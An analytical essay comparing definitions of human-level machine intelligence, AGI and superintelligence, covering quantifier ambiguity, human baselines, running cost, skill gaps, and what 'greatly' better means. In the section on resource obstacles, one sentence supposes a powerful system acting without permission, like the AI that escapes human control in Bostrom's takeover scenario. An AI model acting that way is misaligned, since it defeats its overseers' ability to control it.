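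The choice of comparison group can also change the verdict on a single result. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became known for reaching the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a later analysis that put it at the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam, but the 48th percentile of those who passed. So GPT-4 did better than the typical candidate but slightly worse than the typical person who passes and goes on to practise law.

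### "Every human in most professions"

In Müller and Bostrom's poll, HLMI can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", while superintelligence "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Neither definition mentions cost and both cover "most" professions, so they differ only in baseline and margin. Whether superintelligence entails HLMI depends on how one reads the definitions, though one would expect it to, because its baseline and margin are both higher.

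*Scope Dominance with Generalized Quantifiers* (Ben-Avi and Winter, 2009) studies sentences with this kind of ambiguity, such as "A guard is standing in front of more than half of the churches." Most people would picture a different guard at each of those churches, but the sentence could also describe one guard standing in front of all of them.

Müller and Bostrom's sentence can mean that, in most professions, the AI is far better than every human. It can also mean that, for any given human, the AI is far better than that human in most professions. On the second reading, the professions in which the AI is far better can differ from person to person.

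Superintelligence entails HLMI if its definition is read profession by profession. An AI that is far better than everyone in most professions is also far better than the typical human in those same professions, whether "typical human" means the typical person or the typical practitioner.

The entailment does not hold if the definition is read person by person. Suppose the world contains five people, A to E, and five professions. In the table, "AI" means the AI is far better than that person at that profession, and a dash means the person is better.

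| | A | B | C | D | E | People the AI beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession 1 | AI | AI | – | – | – | 2 of 5 |
| Profession 2 | – | – | AI | AI | – | 2 of 5 |
| Profession 3 | AI | – | – | – | AI | 2 of 5 |
| Profession 4 | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | 5 of 5 |
| Profession 5 | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | 5 of 5 |
| Professions in which the AI wins | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

The AI beats A in four of the five professions and each of the other people in three, so it is far better than each human in most professions. But in professions 1, 2 and 3 it beats only two of the five people, which puts it below the median person. It does as well as a typical human in only two of the five professions, so it is not HLMI. The same result holds for a much larger population, because replacing each person with more than a billion people of identical abilities would leave every proportion the same.

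Ben-Avi and Winter report a 1986 theorem by the logician Dag Westerståhl that covers the general case. The profession-by-profession reading always entails the person-by-person one. The reverse entailment fails when there are at least two people and three professions, if "most" means more than half, as in the formal definition in *Generalized Quantifiers*. For instance, suppose the professions are nursing, carpentry and teaching, and one person beats the AI only in nursing while another beats it only in carpentry. The AI is better than each of them in two of the three professions, but better than both only in teaching.

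### How large a majority is enough

The five-by-five example has the same structure as a voting puzzle that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three proposals. Each proposal passes by three votes to two, yet three of the five voters oppose two of the three proposals, so most voters lose on most proposals. In the AI example, professions correspond to voters and people correspond to proposals. The AI beats each person in most professions, yet in most professions it loses to most people.

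The puzzle can't arise when the majorities are large enough. *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (Wagner 1984) proves a general limit. For the simplest case, suppose the AI is below the median person in at least half of all professions. It beats fewer than half of all people in each of those professions and at most everyone in the others, so it wins less than 75 percent of all pairings of a person with a profession. An AI that wins 75 percent or more must therefore be at least as good as the median person in most professions. In the five-by-five example, the AI wins 16 of 25 pairings, or 64 percent.

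The entailment would be repaired, even on the person-by-person reading, if "most" meant at least three-quarters in the definition of superintelligence and more than half in the definition of HLMI, provided the typical human is the median person.

Making "most" equally strict in both definitions would not be enough for the superintelligence definition to entail the HLMI definition. If we add 15 professions in which the AI beats everyone, it beats each person in at least 18 of 20 professions, or 90 percent. But it is still below the median person in three of the 20, so it reaches the typical human's level in only 85 percent and fails a definition of HLMI that requires 90 percent.

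Everybody in the example can do every job, but real people specialize, which makes the person-by-person reading much easier to satisfy. Suppose a machine has the skill of a second-year apprentice in each of 100 professions, and nobody has trained for more than five of them. The machine is then far better than any given person in at least 95. On the person-by-person reading it is superintelligent, even though every qualified practitioner does better work in their own profession. Whether it is also HLMI depends on whether "typical human" means the typical person, whom it beats in all 100 professions, or the typical practitioner, whom it beats in none.

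Müller and Bostrom probably meant the profession-by-profession reading, since they can hardly have wanted to call a universal apprentice superintelligent. But the questionnaire that respondents saw, printed in the paper's appendix, has "any human" where the paper's main text has "every human". This conveys the intended reading slightly less well, because "any" makes it a little more natural to think of people one at a time. Nobody knows how the 170 respondents read the question, so their median answer, a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, may mix the two readings.

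The authors' later regret about "most" matters here too. Suppose an AI is far better than everyone in 60 of 100 professions, but those 60 employ only a tenth of all workers. The AI meets both definitions if "most" refers to the number of professions, but neither if it refers to the professions in which most people work. The entailment holds under both readings, and fails only for a respondent who counts professions in one question and workers in the other.

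### How quickly AI has crossed the human range

The choice of human baseline changes a forecast only by the time AI takes to progress from typical to the best human performance. In games, this took decades. Histories of this progress cover chess, draughts, Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and the video game StarCraft (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). *AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds a form of poker and the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

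| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional | About 21 |
| Limit hold'em poker | Above average, 1997 | Superhuman, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | Average, 2015 | Superhuman, 2017 | 2 |

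The lower ends of these ranges are uncertain. AI Impacts found no reliable ratings for the earliest chess programs, and developers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so nobody really knows when they passed the average player. The rows also define the upper end differently. For ImageNet, "superhuman" means half the reported human error rate of 5.1 percent, which is not the same as beating the best person. AI Impacts (2020) used other milestones for the same contest and found that AI took three years to go from untrained to trained human level.

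All of these systems were built for a single task. General-purpose models have moved through the range faster, at least on written tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab started from a method for putting AI models and tests on a common scale and added groups of people as if they were models. It estimates that the best models passed the average person in December 2022, skilled people from other fields in February 2024 and experts in the field in May 2025. If progress continues in a straight line, they will reach top performers in October 2027. Experts are halfway between the average person and top performers on this scale, so each half would take AI 29 months.

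The upper half is less certain because the level for top performers comes from two scores. One is a leading player's score on a geography test. The other is from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90 percent on a set of competition problems, which is little evidence of what the best mathematicians can do in research.

The Lab also left out eight of 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average person appeared more capable than the experts. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense questions and experts on difficult science, so the two groups had rarely done the same tasks.

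Other measurements from 2025 and 2026 also show AI passing experts before it passes the best humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that only around 200 active users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, still had higher ratings than the best AI coders. On some machine-learning problems, AI matched experts when both had up to about four hours, but it did worse on longer, complex work. The time limit is therefore part of the baseline, because the same expert is harder to beat when given a month instead of an afternoon.

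Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that between 2023 and 2026 AI passed expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software benchmarks and structured medical diagnosis, while people kept a decisive advantage in staying reliable over long tasks and learning from few examples. Passing experts on a benchmark may change little in the workplace. Epoch AI cites GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but AI's effect on the economy remained muted.

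*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) measures how much the choice of baseline matters by having workers judge AI output on the same job tasks against several standards. Across all the models and tasks, the output was at least minimally sufficient in 60 percent of cases, at least as good as an average worker's in 49.7 percent, and better than a human worker's in 27 percent. The percentages had to fall in that order because work that meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones, but the drop from 49.7 to 27 is steep. The paper projects that this gap will shrink by 2030, with 85 to 96 percent of output reaching average quality and 78 to 91 percent better than average.

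### The 90th-percentile milestone

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) about its AGI milestone. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

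Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

A footnote on the same page instead describes the milestone as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In an occupation with a million members, 100,000 people are at or above the 90th percentile, so an AI could satisfy the main definition while tens of thousands of them still outperformed it.

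Even on the profession-by-profession reading, reaching the milestone doesn't entail superintelligence as Müller and Bostrom define it, or vice versa. An affordable AI at the 95th percentile in every task of every occupation would reach the milestone, but it would not surpass the best humans in any profession. An AI far better than everyone alive in 60 percent of professions would be superintelligent by their definition, but it would miss the milestone if it did badly in even one office profession.

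## Superintelligent systems that are costly or lack a skill they could acquire

A hypothetical machine is far better than every living expert at every task, including manual work, which it does by controlling robots. But it needs so much computing power that doing what a person does in an hour costs $100,000. A good tax lawyer charges $500 an hour and a cleaner $20, and no cheaper machine does either job as well as they do.

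This machine is a superintelligence by Bostrom's 2014 definition, which sets no limit on cost. But HLMI has not arrived, because Grace and colleagues require machines to do every task more cheaply than human workers, and the lawyer is 200 times cheaper than the machine. Unlike the machine with terrible taste, which fell short in two of 100 domains, this one has no weak domains, so the entailment fails only because of its cost.

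Bostrom wrote about "cognitive performance", which is separate from value for money. The money IBM spent on Deep Blue, for example, didn't make its chess any worse. Anyone who wants cost to count has to put it in the definition. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) does mention cost when it asks about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", which it explains as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". The $100,000 machine still qualifies under this wording, but it wouldn't if the "or" were an "and".

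Dropping the price clause from the human-level definition would also repair the entailment in this example, but the clause is needed for questions about jobs and economic growth, which depend on whether the machine costs no more than a person. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) points out that human ability at any price matters for some other questions, such as how people will react to the machine or whether it might acquire resources illegally.

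### How quickly the price could fall

The machine would probably not stay so expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that, among the models offering the best value, the price of achieving a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling thirteenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) fell much more slowly, by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and not at all in the last six months of that period.

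Here is how long the $100,000 machine would take to undercut the two workers at these rates:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cheaper than the $500 lawyer after | Cheaper than the $20 cleaner after |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteenfold | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Fivefold | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 40 percent | 10.4 years | 16.7 years |

The faster rates are probably the better guide, because HLMI needs only one machine per task that costs less than the worker, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. But the faster rates could be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. There may also be a size below which no model is generally capable, and costs would fall more slowly as models approached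 it.

HLMI covers every task, so the cleaner's column determines when it is reached. In practice, cleaning might take less computing than tax law, in which case the machine would undercut the cleaner sooner. The definition also doesn't specify where the human workers live, and a cleaner in Dhaka earns far less than one in Geneva. A more generous cost limit would be met earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone allows a system to cost five times as much as human labour, and if the system's cost falls tenfold each year, it would meet that limit about eight months before it matched the cost of human labour.

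There would be no wait if the first superintelligence were cheap from its first day, but recent trends give some reason to doubt that it would be. Gundlach and colleagues found that while the price of a fixed level of performance was falling, the price of running the most advanced models was rising three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning per question. The first superintelligence would presumably be one of the most advanced models of its day. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) raises the possibility of an initial period in which "human-level" systems cost more than equivalent human labour. Ord sees an advantage in this, since researchers could study the systems, and world leaders could see them at work, before the systems transformed society.

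In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord also estimated what AI agents cost for each hour of a software engineer's work they do. The engineer costs about $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, cost $40 an hour at its cheapest, but $350 on tasks of about an hour and a half, the longest it could complete half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. These figures are probably too high. Ord notes that the prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimated from an older model's. The method also takes a spending limit high enough for a model's longest successes and divides it by the length of a much shorter task. It is still plausible that the hourly cost rises with task length, since a model is likely to need the most computing on work at the edge of its ability.

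Company bills are weaker evidence that AI costs more than people for the same work. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them*, quotes an Nvidia vice president whose team spends far more on computing than on its employees, but that team may be getting far more work done.

A fast enough fall in prices would shorten the gap between the two arrival dates, but it would not restore the entailment, which requires that a gap be impossible.

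### Able now or able later

A superintelligent system could also be cheap but lack one skill. Suppose it is far better than every human at everything except growing wine grapes. It has read every book about this, but it prunes badly and picks the grapes too early, because growers learn much of what they know from years in a particular vineyard and have never written it down. No other machine does any better. After several seasons of practice, this system would surpass every human grower.

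Whether HLMI has arrived depends on whether "can" in its definition covers only what a system can do now or also what it could learn to do. A gifted linguist who has never studied Portuguese can't interpret at a meeting this afternoon, but could reasonably accept an interpreting job in Lisbon that starts next year, since there is time to learn the language.

In AI Impacts' questionnaire, HLMI exists when machines "can accomplish" every task. Full automation of labour has arrived when "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation. Individual tasks such as folding laundry count as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do them within a year, even if the lab doesn't want to.

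"Could be built", the wording for full automation, is easier to satisfy than "can accomplish", the wording for HLMI, since any machine that exists could be built. Respondents to the 2016 and 2023 surveys gave much later dates for full automation than for HLMI, although the wording alone would suggest earlier ones, so the choice of verb probably had little influence on them.

"Could be built" also needs a time limit. If machines can ever do every job, then in a sense engineers could have built them in 1950, given another century or so, and full automation would count as already achieved by then. The one-year limit that AI Impacts applies to individual tasks would solve this problem. With the same limit in the HLMI definition, the machine that can't grow wine would still fall short, because it needs several harvests and gets only one a year.

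Bostrom's book makes a related distinction between direct and indirect reach. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, describes three kinds of superintelligence: one that is much faster than a human mind, one that consists of many smaller intellects working together, and one that thinks in ways people can't. These would be good at different tasks, so their direct reach differs. But each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. If "can" refers to indirect reach, the machine can already grow wine. But "eventually" could mean a long time, and people who forecast arrival dates need to know how long.

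### The gap-filling argument

Many people would reply that a superintelligence wouldn't leave such a gap open for long. *Superintelligence 8*, the guide to a later chapter of the same book, gives the core of the argument: an AI with strong AI research skills might be able to build its own social skills. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The superintelligence is far better than humans at AI research and engineering.
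2. Machines are capable of having the skills it lacks.
3. It has the computing power, materials and data to acquire those skills, and permission to do so.
4. So machines will soon do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Bostrom's 2014 definition doesn't guarantee the premise about engineering, because AI research and engineering could be among the exceptions it allows. A superintelligence with that gap might surpass every human doctor, judge and historian but be no better than its owners at improving itself. Human engineers would have to add the missing skills, which they have already failed to do once. This case is much harder to construct under the 1998 definition, which requires a superintelligence to far surpass the best human brains in scientific creativity.

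A machine might also be much better than human researchers overall and still need them for particular jobs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a collection of tasks, some of which only people can do. Progress on one kind of task can't fully make up for a lack of progress on another, so the human tasks hold back the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research output can't exceed the output of the human researchers alone by more than a factor of

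(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With Tadepalli's value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 6 if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90 percent. Human bottlenecks would therefore slow a half-automated laboratory badly. They would matter much less to a machine that deserved to be called far better than humans at AI research, since it could presumably do nearly all of the tasks. AI has not reached that point. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered the question of whether AI can automate AI research and development with "Not yet".

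The premise that machines can have the missing skills is probably true of wine and almost anything else people learn to do. HLMI already disregards advantages that come purely from being human. But it also requires machines to do tasks "better" than people, which is impossible when people already do a task perfectly. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, for example, and no machine can improve on perfect play. If even one paid task is like this, machines can only match people at it, and HLMI read literally will never arrive. Counting speed as part of doing a task better would fix most such cases. Bostrom's definition avoids the problem as long as such tasks make up only a few of its domains, because it requires a superintelligence to outperform people only in "virtually all" of them.

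A lack of resources could be a more ordinary obstacle. If learning winegrowing took the equivalent of 10,000 hours of expert research, the $100,000-an-hour machine would need a billion dollars, and its owners might not think wine was worth the money. They might also refuse permission, or a government might forbid the machine to modify itself. A powerful enough system might act without permission, like the AI that escapes human control in Bostrom's takeover scenario, but it would still need a reason to learn winegrowing. AI Impacts' definition of "feasible" sets aside whether people are willing, so a refusal wouldn't matter under it, but a shortage of money or data would still matter if even the best-resourced labs faced it.

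The three premises also don't establish that any of this happens "soon". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, criticizes Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power. A supercomputer might compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but without being much more capable. The objection is weaker here than against Bostrom, because the first premise concerns how well the machine does research, not how large its brain is. But even excellent research can be slow when it depends on the outside world.

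A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one would experience a thousand years of thought between one annual harvest and the next. It could learn a great deal in a single season by planting ten thousand experimental plots at once, but it could not find out in that time how a vine behaves in its tenth year, unless it could simulate the vine well enough not to need the real one. It would face the same difficulty with medical trials that follow patients for five years.

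### A prediction with a time limit

If the premises hold, and the slowest missing skill takes L years to acquire, then human-level AI arrives at most L years after superintelligence. Writing T for an arrival date:

T(HLMI) ≤ T(superintelligence) + L

An entailment would give the same inequality with L equal to zero, and it would hold in every possible world. The inequality here holds only where the machine is good at engineering, has money and data, and doesn't need to do anything as slow as growing a vineyard. No definition of superintelligence mentioned so far guarantees all of these conditions, so the conclusion is a prediction, even if L is one week. Someone forecasting to the nearest year could ignore a week, but not ten years.

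The argument still limits what a forecaster can consistently believe. Let q be the probability that machines fill the gap within L years, given that superintelligence arrives by year t. Then:

P(HLMI by t + L) ≥ q × P(superintelligence by t)

Carla, the invented forecaster who broke the entailment rule at all three dates, gave superintelligence a 60 percent chance by 2045. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance of filling the gap within three years, she has to give HLMI at least 54 percent by 2048. Her HLMI forecasts of 50 percent by 2045 and 80 percent by 2060 are consistent with that, so she can accept the gap-filling argument without changing any of her numbers.

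The same argument applies to price, since a system that is a superb engineer could work on making itself cheaper. Tadepalli's results suggest that this might be slower than acquiring a missing skill. Tadepalli examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new computing power or staff. That would require AI to take over more research tasks and to get more work out of the same computing power, with returns to research effort above 1 for both. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations. The uncertainty is large because existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

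Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the simulations. This figure isn't the probability that a superintelligence would fill its gaps, because learning to grow wine takes far less than a runaway acceleration of all AI research. The simulations also leave out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training new AI models, either of which could slow the learning.

### One system or many machines

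HLMI requires that "machines", plural, can do every task, so another machine can supply a skill that a superintelligence lacks. Suppose a superintelligence meets HLMI's standard on every task except making wine. If another machine already makes better wine than any person, and more cheaply, then HLMI arrives on the same day as the superintelligence.

The plural makes HLMI easier to reach, though perhaps not by much. If a superintelligence lacked two skills, and specialist machines had an independent 70 percent chance of covering each one, they would have a 49 percent chance of covering both. But the chances are probably neither independent nor that high. A skill that a superintelligence can't master is probably hard for other machines too, unless a specialist has something the superintelligence lacks, such as forty years of private harvest records.

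Specialized machines can help with price too. The $100,000 machine doesn't have to become cheaper at tax law if an inexpensive program already does it better than human lawyers. But for each task, a single machine has to be both better and cheaper than human workers. A brilliant robot surgeon that costs $100,000 an hour and a clumsy one that costs $5 don't together meet the definition of HLMI, because neither beats a human surgeon on both quality and cost.

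If a definition of human-level AI required one machine to do every task, a superintelligence that couldn't make wine would not meet it just because a separate machine in Bordeaux could. Bostrom's superintelligence has to be a single intellect, but his book allows that intellect to be a collective of smaller ones. If the superintelligence and the wine machine worked together closely enough to count as one mind, the superintelligence could make wine. It is unclear how closely they would have to work together. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies and the scientific community, and a loose network of machines that pass jobs to one another might be more like a company than a mind.

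HLMI can also come before superintelligence, because its definition refers to machines in the plural. Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that fast progress in AI need not be concentrated in one system, and could be spread across something like an entire economy of machines that grow together. Those machines could collectively do every task better and more cheaply than people, even if each was good at only a few. HLMI would then exist without any single machine being a superintelligence.

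## Whether human-level AI would already be superintelligent

Whether human-level AI would already be superintelligent depends on how much the definition of human-level AI requires. A machine that does 60 of 100 professions as well as a typical person and fails at the other 40 meets Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, but nobody would call it a superintelligence. Other definitions require so much that a machine could hardly meet them without being far better than people at a great many things.

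A machine that has to match people at every mental skill to count as "human-level" will probably be far ahead of them in many skills by the time it qualifies. People might find "very super-human" a better description of it than "human-level". AI Impacts makes this argument by quoting a post from the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 online series about Bostrom's book.

### Waiting for the slowest skill

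Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A machine is human-level only once it is at least as good as a human at every skill.
2. Machines reach human level in different skills at different times.
3. After reaching human level in a skill, machines keep getting better at it.
4. So when the slowest skill reaches human level, the machine is already far ahead in many others.

Only the first premise comes from the definition. The other two are predictions about technology.

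Here is an invented machine with five skills. People score 100 in each, and the machine starts at 20 in each.

| Skill | Points gained per year | Score in year 5 | Score in year 10 | Reaches 100 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 220 | 420 | Year 2 |
| Translation | 20 | 120 | 220 | Year 4 |
| Medical diagnosis | 16 | 100 | 180 | Year 5 |
| Negotiation | 10 | 70 | 120 | Year 8 |
| Interior design | 8 | 60 | 100 | Year 10 |

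The machine becomes human-level in year 10, when interior design becomes the last of the five skills to catch up. By then it scores more than four times the human level in mathematics. If all five skills had risen by 8 points a year, every score would be exactly 100 in year 10, and the machine would not be superhuman in any skill.

A machine's lead over humans in a skill is its yearly gain multiplied by the years since it matched them. If progress stops at human level, the machine has no lead. This might happen in translation if customers were satisfied with human-level quality and nobody paid for anything better.

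Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce the person's behaviour, could be a stronger objection to the argument. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out that beyond a certain point, emulating a brain better doesn't make it more intelligent. A set of emulations of an ordinary surgeon, an ordinary lawyer and so on through every occupation, all running at normal human speed, would match typical practitioners at every task and surpass them at none. Being "at least as good at every task" therefore doesn't entail superintelligence.

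Today's AI has very uneven abilities. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks because current models already are. By their definition, an AGI only has to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, so an AI could qualify before its slowest-improving skills reach that level.

### Better at everything, or greatly better

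The HLMI definition used by Grace and colleagues requires more than performance "at least as good" as that of humans, because machines must do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. Bostrom's superintelligence has to exceed humans only in "virtually all domains of interest". If a single system does all the tasks, and both definitions compare it with the same people, then the only further requirement for superintelligence is that the system exceed them "greatly".

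Because of the word "greatly", being HLMI does not entail being superintelligent. A system that does every task one percent better and one percent more cheaply than the best human worker would be HLMI, but it would not greatly exceed that worker's performance.

Some definitions of superintelligence have no such word. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Fast Company Middle East that he uses the term "for AGIs that are better than humans", and the one-percent machine would qualify. In *the road to superintelligence*, Chace sets the bar even lower and uses the term for an AI that can do any cognitive task an adult human can, which makes human-level AI and superintelligence practically the same thing. Chace adds that such a system will be dramatically superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic, but this is a prediction, much like the one AI Impacts makes, and not part of the definition.

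Other writers treat the margin as a real difference. In one trajectory in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, "with significant advantages in certain domains". If its advantages are significant only in those domains, this AI does not meet Bostrom's definition.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts superintelligence that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog quotes the group's definition of AGI as AI "at least as good as top human experts" at virtually all cognitive tasks, and complains that it is useless unless "virtually" has a precise meaning. The complaint is fair for either date alone, but both definitions contain "virtually", so the time between the dates depends almost entirely on what "much" means.

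### How much better is "greatly"?

Bostrom doesn't give a number. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, notes that Bostrom concedes the vagueness of the book's other definition, which also contains the word "greatly". A vague word can still have clear cases. One percent better is not greatly better, and a person is greatly better than a mouse at almost any intellectual task. There is a lot of room between those two, and the machine with five skills shows how much can depend on it. Suppose four skills out of five count as "virtually all":

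| Score that counts as "greatly" better | Superintelligence arrives in | Compared with human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Year 9 | One year earlier |
| 120 | Year 10 | Same time |
| 150 | Year 13 | Three years later |
| 200 | Year 18 | Eight years later |

The machine is the same in every row, so a forecaster who gives one date for both milestones may be reasonable. The dates would have to be equal if each definition entailed the other. Neither does, so either milestone could also come first. Rounding to the nearest year can also hide a gap of a few months. And HLMI has to be cheap as well as good, so a machine's other skills may keep improving while its price falls.

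However, AI Impacts' argument doesn't by itself justify equal dates. AI Impacts concludes that the first human-level machine will be much better at *many* skills, while Bostrom's definition requires *virtually all*. The score of 420 in mathematics doesn't affect the dates in the table, which all depend on negotiation, the second-slowest skill. Someone who expects both milestones in 2040 has to believe that nearly every skill will be well past human level when the last one reaches it.

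Whether HLMI would already be superintelligent may depend on whether speed counts. *Superintelligence 5* compares becoming more intelligent to becoming a better baker, who can bake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. Ten times the speed is easy to define, but it isn't obvious what ten times the quality would be. If speed counts, a machine that drafts a contract only slightly better than the best lawyer, but in ten seconds, already greatly exceeds the lawyer. HLMI would probably be fast at most mental work, so on this reading it would often be superintelligent as soon as it was built.

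*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* replaces "greatly" with a statistical test. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires, among other conditions, that a superintelligent agent beat groups of experts by a large enough standardized margin in each family of tasks:

m = (agent's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

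A statistically significant lead can be tiny. Suppose the agent leads by one point on average, and the differences on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 10. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 2 and m is 0.5, which is little evidence of a lead. If the test has 2,500 tasks instead, the standard error falls to 0.2 and m rises to 5, which is overwhelming evidence of a lead, even though the agent is no better and still leads by only one point.

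Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should be perhaps ten times faster. The one-percent machine would fail this test if it worked alone. But they also say that a system that matched experts in a broad range of tasks, and surpassed them in none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI (artificial superintelligence). This makes sense because no human is an expert in everything.

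Thousands of copies of the one-percent machine might pass if they could work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) treats coordination as a separate ability. The paper calls AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human at every task, and reserves "ASI" for AI that also beats every human at coordination and becomes more productive per copy as the team grows. In its worked example, the tasks are coding and writing, and the best people score 9 at one and 1 at the other on an open-ended scale. A firm of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 units per person. A machine that scores 10 at both tasks would beat every member of the firm at each, but if its copies couldn't coordinate at all, they would produce at most about 12 units each by the same formula.

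Whether those machines are HLMI depends on what counts as a task. People are paid to run firms, so "every task" presumably includes running one. In that case, HLMI also requires superhuman coordination and is closer to superintelligence than the label "supercompetent" suggests.

### Three levels on a single scale

Chalmers places superintelligence far above human-level AI. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. If intelligence is a single number, AI++ entails AI+, and AI+ entails AI, because a number above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. The lower levels don't entail the higher ones, so Chalmers argues separately for each step up.

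The case for AI is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ relies on "extendible" methods, which developers can easily improve. Someone who creates AI with a learning algorithm, for example, can probably improve the algorithm soon afterwards. Emulation isn't extendible, but Chalmers thinks it would help people find a method that is. The step to AI++ relies on I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

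Chalmers conservatively allows up to several decades for each of the last two steps. Others have expected AI to go from ordinary to exceptional human ability in almost no time because people's brains are so similar in size, but Grace (2015) finds in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that this argument doesn't straightforwardly work.

The last step also depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that the first machine designs one that is 10 percent more intelligent, which designs one that is 5 percent more intelligent, with each later gain half the previous one. No machine in the series would be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first, so there could be AI+ forever without AI++.

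All of this assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Chalmers accepts that AI+ and AI++ would not make sense without some way to compare intelligence. In the example of the coders and writers, the comparison depends on how the two skills are combined. Imas and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses heavily, so a coder with scores of 9 and 1 gets 1.8, while a machine that scores 2 at both gets 2. The machine beats every individual human on this measure, which would make it AI+, yet any coder is far better at coding and any writer far better at writing. With an ordinary average, the coder gets 5 and the machine still gets 2, so it is no longer AI+. Without an agreed way to combine skills, nobody can say which of them is more intelligent, and neither result shows that the machine can match people task by task.

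Even when everyone agrees on the order of intelligence, whether a machine counts as AI++ can depend on the scale. Suppose a mouse scores 1, the most intelligent human 100 and a machine 1,000. The machine is 900 points above the human, who is only 99 above the mouse, so it is AI++. If we replace each score with its base-10 logarithm, the scores become 0, 2 and 3. The machine is then one point above the human, who is two above the mouse, so it is no longer AI++. Chalmers recognizes the problem of rescaling and asks for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence, but then what counts as "greatly" more intelligent depends on those intuitions.

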